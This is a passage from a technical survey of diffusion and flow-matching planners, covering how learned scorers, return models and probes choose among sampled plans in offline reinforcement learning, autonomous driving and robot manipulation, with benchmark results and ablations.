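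Shan and colleagues mixed 10%, 20% or 30% expert trajectories into weaker locomotion data to make 27 datasets. The better of their two variants ranked first or second on 25 of them, but choosing the better variant for each dataset overstates the method's performance. Averaged over all 27, Diffuser scored 69.0, the simpler variant 73.9 and the variant with reachable states 69.3. The contrastive training does change the planner itself, because it led to more high rewards on the two datasets they examined even with the return model switched off during sampling.

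*Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) changes the loss in three ways. Its planner, DMEMM, weights each recording in proportion to its return. Weighting the maze recordings by discounted return would raise the corridor's share of the training signal from 10% to 24%. The loss also penalises planned states that differ from the predictions of a learned dynamics model, and favours plans with high predicted reward. At planning time, gradients from the reward and dynamics models also guide the sampling.

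DMEMM averaged 87.9 in locomotion, compared with 77.5 for Diffuser and 84.6 for Hierarchical Diffuser. In ablations on six Hopper and Walker2d datasets, the average score fell by 3.0 points without the dynamics loss, 2.6 without the dynamics guidance, 1.6 without the reward loss, and 1.1 without the weighting. Every reduced version still beat Diffuser by at least 9 points. Some of the lead over Diffuser may come from other settings, since Zhang and Guo used 100-step plans and 100 denoising steps, while Diffuser used 32 and 20.

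A cost limit creates a different problem, because the plans with the highest returns often break it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore handle cost and reward separately. Their planner, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion, uses classifier-free guidance to condition on the cost limit and gradient guidance to increase reward. They avoid gradients from a cost model because its predictions correlated poorly with the true costs.

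The reward gradient can still push a plan over the limit. Chen and colleagues counter this by relabelling the returns on which the return model trains:

$$\hat R(\tau) = R(\tau) - c\,h(\tau),$$

where $h$ is 1 if the trajectory incurs any cost in the steps that the agent executes before replanning, and 0 otherwise. With $c = 3$, a trajectory that earns 10 but incurs a cost at once counts as 7, less than a clean trajectory that earns 9. One that earns 10 and incurs its cost later keeps its 10, because replanning may still avoid the cost. The penalty ignores the size of the limit, so it also discourages early costs that a generous budget would allow.

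The planner met the cost limit on 36 of 38 tasks and earned the highest reward among the safe methods on 21.

### When the return model's errors enter the planner

Prior Guidance saves computation at each decision, but DPDP does not, because it still generates and ranks 50 plans before choosing an action. Contrastive Diffuser needs no more computation per decision than Diffuser, while DMEMM also has to compute the gradient of its dynamics model at every denoising step.

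This saving brings a risk, because training can build the return model's mistakes into the planner. Reranking can pick an overrated plan only if the planner samples one, whereas Prior Guidance shifts the starting noise toward whatever plans the return model scores highly. If the learned noise distribution could take any shape, one of the penalties that Ki and colleagues tested would produce Diffuser's exponential weighting, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 would then double $\beta$, which in the earlier example made a rare plan through a wall dominate the samples. Using a single Gaussian offers some protection, because it may be too simple to pick out such a rare plan.

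The AntMaze results show how much damage a weak penalty can do.

| Dataset | One plan, standard noise | Best of 500 plans | Prior Guidance, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Prior Guidance, best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 66.6 | 62.2 | 47.0 | 87.8 |
| Medium, diverse | 63.6 | 84.6 | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| Large, play | 74.8 | 81.0 | 34.5 | 82.4 |
| Large, diverse | 78.8 | 72.0 | 21.8 | 76.0 |

On three of the four datasets, Prior Guidance with $\alpha = 0.1$ scored much lower than the unguided planner. Reranking 500 plans never lost more than 7 points. The low scores may come from overrated plans or from noise unlike the planner's training noise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. On the last dataset, even the best $\alpha$ scored below a single unguided plan, so the return model seems to be little use there.

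The best $\alpha$ was 1 on both medium mazes, 10 on one large maze and 50 on the other. Finding these values took test episodes in the environment, which a learner restricted to recordings can't run. Correcting a mistake later is also harder than with reranking, where a user can replace only the return model. Prior Guidance requires relearning the noise distribution, and Contrastive Diffuser requires retraining the diffusion model. DPDP-inf is more flexible because a new value-trained policy can replace the old one without further fine-tuning.

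DPDP's estimate of value has one advantage over a score for whole plans. Diffusion-QL estimates an action's average return over its possible outcomes, so in the earlier gamble it should value the gamble at 1 and the safe action at 6. But the planner chooses the next state first. If the chosen plan contains the winning state, the gamble explains that step with a likelihood of 0.1 and the safe action with a likelihood of 0. Even a policy that puts 99% on the safe action then gives

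$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.01 + 0 \times 0.99} = 1,$$

and the agent gambles every time.

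## Choosing among sampled plans in driving and robot manipulation

D4RL's recordings include rewards, so a return model can learn from them directly. Recordings of human driving and demonstrations of robot tasks, such as putting a cup on a plate, have no rewards attached. Driving planners and robot policies therefore aim for a goal (which may be an image of the desired outcome), a written instruction, or a driving score that a simulator calculates by formula from the finished drive.

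The scorer that picks among sampled plans then has to learn from other evidence, such as the predicted distance to the goal, the robot's own successes and failures, or simulation results. Since no return is requested, researchers measure the shortfall by comparing the executed plan with the best plan in the same set of candidates. In a simulator, they can measure it exactly by copying the current state and running every candidate from the copy. Even a planner that always picks the best candidate can drive badly if all its candidates are bad.

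Many of these systems use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The network receives a mixture $(1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ of noise $x_0$ and a recorded trajectory $x_1$, and learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from one to the other. Sampling starts from noise and follows the predicted direction $v_\theta$ in a few steps:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t\; v_\theta(x_t, t).$$

These steps add no fresh noise. The driving planners ExecDiffuser, ReCogDrive-IL and HDP use diffusion. The driving planner Alpamayo 1.5, the goal-reaching planner LeFlow and the π0 family of robot policies use flow matching. Reranking works the same way with both methods.

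### ExecDiffuser: the best plan sampled and the plan executed

Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ExecDiffuser*, call the loss from poor selection the sample-to-execution gap. For candidates $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ and an executed plan $\tau^*$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k J(\tau_k) - J(\tau^*)\right],$$

where $J$ is the driving score after following a plan for eight seconds without replanning. The maximum includes plans that the planner's own safety check rejected, so the gap counts wrongly rejected plans as well as badly ranked ones. Moments when the check rejects every candidate don't enter the average.

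ExecDiffuser's scorer never trains on these simulated outcomes. Each candidate instead gets a training cost $A_k$, which adds its distance from the human driver's recorded path to hand-written penalties for leaving the road or route, coming close to other vehicles, making slow progress and moving harshly. The costs become preferences $p_k \propto e^{-A_k/\eta}$, where $\eta$ sets how sharply low-cost plans win, and the scorer learns to reproduce them from its outputs $u_k$:

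$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k p_k \log \frac{e^{u_k/\xi}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\xi}}.$$

The constant $\xi$ plays the same role for the scorer's outputs. The loss has the same form as the contrastive energy prediction loss, with preferences in place of returns. The human's future path isn't available on the road, so the scorer must infer the preference from the candidate, the scene, the penalties and the previously chosen plan.

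At planning time, ExecDiffuser samples two, four or eight plans, depending on the scene. It discards those that leave the drivable area or would soon hit another road user, then executes the remaining plan with the highest $u_k$. If none remain, the car follows a fixed braking routine. The planner repeats this process ten times a second.

Shuo Pei and colleagues tested it in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. They first improved the plan generator and kept the selector, which was trained by imitation. The best available plan improved, but the plan that was executed got slightly worse. The table also includes two later experiments with the final generator.

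| Generator and selector | Best candidate | Executed plan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic generator, imitation selector | 90.33 | 89.82 | 0.51 |
| Improved generator, imitation selector | 91.36 | 89.64 | 1.72 |
| Final generator, imitation selector | 92.93 | 90.43 | 2.50 |
| Final generator, learned scorer | 92.93 | 92.31 | 0.62 |

The decline in the second row is only 0.18 points, though it occurred in all five training runs. By the third row, the executed plan is better than at the start. If the imitation selector stayed the same throughout, better candidates eventually helped, but the executed plan gained 0.61 points while the best candidate gained 2.60.

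An ablation kept the final generator fixed and added the selector's components one at a time. The last column gives the driving score in ordinary scenarios where other vehicles react to the car and the planner keeps replanning.

| Selector | Finds the best candidate | Gap | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 56.4% | 2.50 | 83.3 |
| Fixed sum of the penalties | 68.9% | 1.82 | 84.2 |
| Learned scorer without the penalties | 70.7% | 1.57 | 84.5 |
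| With the penalties as inputs | 78.1% | 1.06 | 85.6 |
| With the safety check | 82.4% | 0.84 | 86.1 |
| With the previous plan as an input | 86.6% | 0.62 | 87.1 |

Selection added 3.8 points here. Improving the generator while keeping the full selector fixed added 3.2 points on the same scenarios, so the generator and selector matter about equally.

Averaged over six nuPlan settings, ExecDiffuser scored 85.6, compared with 84.3 for the flow-based FlowDrive and 81.6 for Diffusion Planner, an earlier diffusion system. Shuo Pei and colleagues retrained FlowDrive and Diffusion Planner under the same conditions with five seeds. On InterPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive situations, ExecDiffuser scored 38.4, FlowDrive 37.0 and Diffusion Planner 24.7, so ExecDiffuser's lead over FlowDrive is modest on both benchmarks.

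PDM-Closed, an older planner that also selects among trajectory proposals, has higher published scores than ExecDiffuser in four of the six settings. It leads by 5.0 points on the ordinary scenarios when other vehicles react. Its average is still lower, mainly because it scored 65.1 on a set of hard scenarios with non-reacting traffic, where ExecDiffuser scored 79.1.

An early choice of plan evidently still matters after the planner replans, because it leaves the car in a better or worse position. Shuo Pei and colleagues tested this by making the car follow the first part of the plan picked by one selector or another, then handing control to the same full planner for the rest of the eight seconds. The final score was 0.51 points higher after half a second on the learned scorer's plan than after half a second on the imitation selector's, and the difference grew to 1.90 points after four seconds.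 But the planner normally replans after a tenth of a second, so a single bad choice should matter less than even the shortest of these tests suggests.

The safety check depends on predicting what other road users will do. It accepted an unsafe plan in 2.7% of all states tested and in 5.1% of those at intersections with blocked views (about 47 of 906). In about seven of those 47 states, a collision was less than a second away.

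### Choosing before the plans are finished

Reranking normally denoises every candidate fully and then discards all but one. Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, found that a planner can often choose much earlier. They left three trained planners unchanged and recorded each network's activations during the first denoising evaluation of 16 candidates. A linear probe, a weighted sum of those activations fitted by ridge regression, predicted how good each finished plan would be relative to the others for the same scene.

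The planner completes only the candidate that the probe ranks highest. With $N$ candidates and $T$ evaluations per plan, this takes $N + T - 1$ evaluations instead of $NT$.

| Planner | Random candidate | Early choice | Best of 16 | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo, one camera (metres) | 3.76 | 3.09 | 1.67 | 25 instead of 160 |
| Alpamayo, four cameras (metres) | 1.98 | 1.72 | 0.68 | 25 instead of 160 |
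| ReCogDrive-IL (driving score) | 86.1 | 87.1 | 90.1 | 20 instead of 80 |
| HDP (driving score) | 88.6 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 26 instead of 176 |

Alpamayo's plans are scored by their average distance from the human driver's path, so lower is better. The probes recovered between 20% and 32% of the improvement that a perfect choice of plan would have given. On Alpamayo with four cameras, a simpler rule did slightly better (1.65 metres) by picking the finished plan closest to the average of all 16, but it needs all 16 plans to be finished first.

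Early selection reduces time less than it reduces evaluations because the planner must process the camera images either way. Switching from the averaging rule to early selection cut Alpamayo's total time from 4.09 to 2.30 seconds with one camera and from 8.24 to 4.04 seconds with four.

Waiting until the last evaluation to apply a probe clearly helped only ReCogDrive-IL, which gained 0.36 points. That planner adds fresh noise during denoising, so part of the outcome is still undecided after the first evaluation, which may explain the gain. Without this noise, waiting gained only 0.06 points. Removing the noise also changes the candidates, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

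The probes were much better at picking a plan than at ranking all of them. For ReCogDrive-IL, the probe put only 48.7% of pairs in the right order, slightly worse than tossing a coin, yet the plans it picked were better than average. The driving score helps explain how this can happen:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays within the drivable area. The fraction combines time to collision (TTC), progress (EP) and comfort (C). Because NC multiplies the other terms, an at-fault collision can reduce the score to zero.

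Pairwise accuracy gives the difference between plans scoring 92 and 93 the same weight as the difference between driving and crashing. Suppose five candidate plans score 93, 92, 91, 90 and 0, where the last is a crash. A probe that ranks the crash last but puts the other four in reverse order gets four of the ten pairs right. It still picks the plan that scores 90, while a random choice averages 73.

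Zhang and colleagues also let the selected plans control a simulated car. For ReCogDrive-IL, the success rate rose from 29.4% to 31.1%. For Alpamayo, with eight candidates and 300 drives per setting, the car made more progress and left the road less often, but collisions rose from 40 to 41 with one camera and from 12 to 14 with four. These increases are too small to show that early selection causes crashes, but there is also no evidence that the probe reduces them. For Alpamayo, the probe was trained on closeness to a human path, which doesn't distinguish a harmless small departure from one that hits a parked car.

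### Reaching a goal image

*LeFlow* (Huang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) plans toward an image of the desired outcome. It uses a frozen world model, a network that encodes images as latents and predicts how an action changes them. LeFlow samples 64 paths from the current latent to the goal's latent, and an inverse dynamics model infers the actions for each path.

Both ends of each path are fixed, much as in Diffuser's inpainting, so every path reaches the goal on paper. LeFlow therefore ignores the sampled endpoint when scoring. It feeds the actions to the world model, obtains a predicted final latent $\hat z_H$ and executes the candidate with the smallest

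$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_2^2.$$

The score reflects both feasibility and success, because an attempt to follow a path that no actions can produce will usually end somewhere else. It still relies on the world model's predictions, so a prediction error can give a bad candidate a good score.

The ablation compared this rule with executing the first path sampled, over 200 episodes per task. Reranking raised success from 77.0% to 87.5% (21 more episodes) on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, and from 94.0% to 96.5% (five more) on PushT, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into place. If the episodes were independent, the Reacher gain is nearly three standard errors, and the PushT gain is small enough to be chance. The other two tasks left almost no room for improvement because both versions succeeded at least 99.5% of the time.

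A deterministic version of LeFlow, which always predicts the same path for a given start and goal, succeeded in 83.0% of Reacher episodes. A single random sample did worse than this and the best of 64 did better, so variety among plans helped on this task only when combined with selection.

Huang and colleagues chose flow over diffusion for speed, because it needs only 16 steps to generate each path. They also tried sampling actions directly, without planning a path first, and reranking them by the same score. This version reached 83.0% on Reacher and 93.5% on PushT, somewhat below the full system on both.

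### Reranking plans or reranking actions

*Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two more closely using π0, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. π0 can already produce different actions from different starting noise. Cercola and colleagues added a small flow model that first samples a plan, such as which of two identical cubes to grasp, and fine-tuned π0's action generator to follow it. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of π0 on the same task without plans.

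A learned critic scored up to six candidates from each system. Each candidate was weighted in proportion to $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is the critic's score, and the reported cost is the weighted average. This weighting applies Diffuser's exponential preference to finished samples. The result depended on which cost the critic was meant to reduce.

- When the cost was the length of the gripper's path, reranking plans reduced it significantly and reranking actions did not. The advantage of plans grew with the number of candidates.
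- When the cost came from a zone around one of the cubes that the gripper should avoid, the two methods did about equally well.

Path length depends heavily on which cube the robot reaches for, so the critic needs workable candidates for both. The action samples were mostly small variations on one strategy. When more were drawn, they reached for both cubes about as often as the plan-based samples, but only 13.3% ended in a successful grasp, compared with 29.5% of the plan-based samples. Avoiding a zone depends more on the local shape of the movement, and small variations may be enough for that.

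The critic can choose between the two cubes only if the candidates include a successful grasp of each, which happens less often when the grasp rate is low. If candidates choose either cube equally often and succeed independently, six candidates will include both grasps roughly 36% of the time at a grasp rate of 29.5%, but only 10% of the time at 13.3%.

The higher grasp rate may partly reflect a better-trained action generator, since the two systems were fine-tuned separately. The test also used only eight held-out scenes and five seeds, all in simulation. The weighted average is calculated from the known outcomes of all the candidates, so it gives the expected result of choosing among them rather than the measured result of a robot carrying out one plan per scene.

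Different plans also have to lead to different behaviour. In another experiment with a newer model, π0.5, the demonstrations initially tied each scene to a habitual choice of bowl. The action generator could mostly infer the choice from the image, and commanding a different plan had little effect. When Cercola and colleagues replaced these demonstrations with pairs showing opposite choices in the same scene, the difference that opposite commands made to the robot's choice rose from 19 to 65 percentage points.

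### How often there is anything to choose

In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much any selector could gain by choosing among candidates from a world action model, which generates actions together with an image of the predicted result. At each of 48 decision points in simulated kitchen tasks, they ran 16 candidates from the same state and let the same policy finish every episode.

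A random choice succeeded 68.9% of the time and a perfect one 79.2%. If $q_t$ is the share of candidates that succeed at decision $t$, the most that selection can add over $n$ decisions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in M}(1 - q_t),$$

where $M$ contains only the decisions with both successes and failures. There were six of these among the 48, and on average 17.7% of their candidates succeeded, which gives the 10.3 points. At the other 42 decisions, all the candidates succeeded or all failed.

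Choosing plans by the model's own value estimate failed at all six mixed decisions. Random choice would have succeeded about once, so six decisions are too few to show that the estimate is worse than chance. In a second set of 64 decisions, choosing by the estimate succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 50.2% for random choice and 59.4% for perfect choice.

Yuan and colleagues found that more varied actions did not lead to more successes. Picking four widely separated candidates out of 32 increased the spread of the actions by 36% compared with taking the first four, but the share of decisions in which at least one of the four led to a successful finish stayed at 72.9%.

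ExecDiffuser's usable plans, those that passed the safety check, varied more when the planner chose how many to sample than when it always sampled eight, even though its plans as a whole varied less. With eight candidates at every decision, the average distance between plans was 2.07 metres overall and 1.49 metres among the usable ones. When the planner chose the number, it sampled 5.5 plans on average, and these distances were 1.89 and 1.66 metres. The driving score with reacting traffic was 87.1, compared with 86.5 for eight candidates, and planning took 60 milliseconds instead of 80.

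A selector's training can also focus on moments when the choice is likely to matter. In *DiVeR*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier to distinguish a robot's successful attempts from its failed ones, and use it to choose among sampled actions. They give more weight to states where the policy's candidates disagree, typically just before a grasp or a placement. They measured success rates in simulated kitchen tasks, using π0.5 with 16 candidates.

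| Choice of action | Success |
|---|---|
| One sample | 43.1% |
| Random choice among 16 | 44.1% |
| Classifier, all states weighted equally | 50.6% |
| Classifier, more weight where candidates disagree | 54.7% |

*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly uses the outcomes of earlier attempts to learn how to choose among samples from a fixed π0.5 policy.

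Disagreement is an imperfect guide, since two candidates can head for different but equally good cubes. Park and colleagues report that it correlates with how much the choice matters when they run the alternatives. They also tested the method on a real robot arm, with 24 attempts at each of four tasks. Success rose from 58.3% with one sample to 65.6% with equal weighting and 71.9% with the full method. The full method succeeded only six more times than equal weighting in 96 attempts, so the benefit of the weighting on real hardware is still uncertain.
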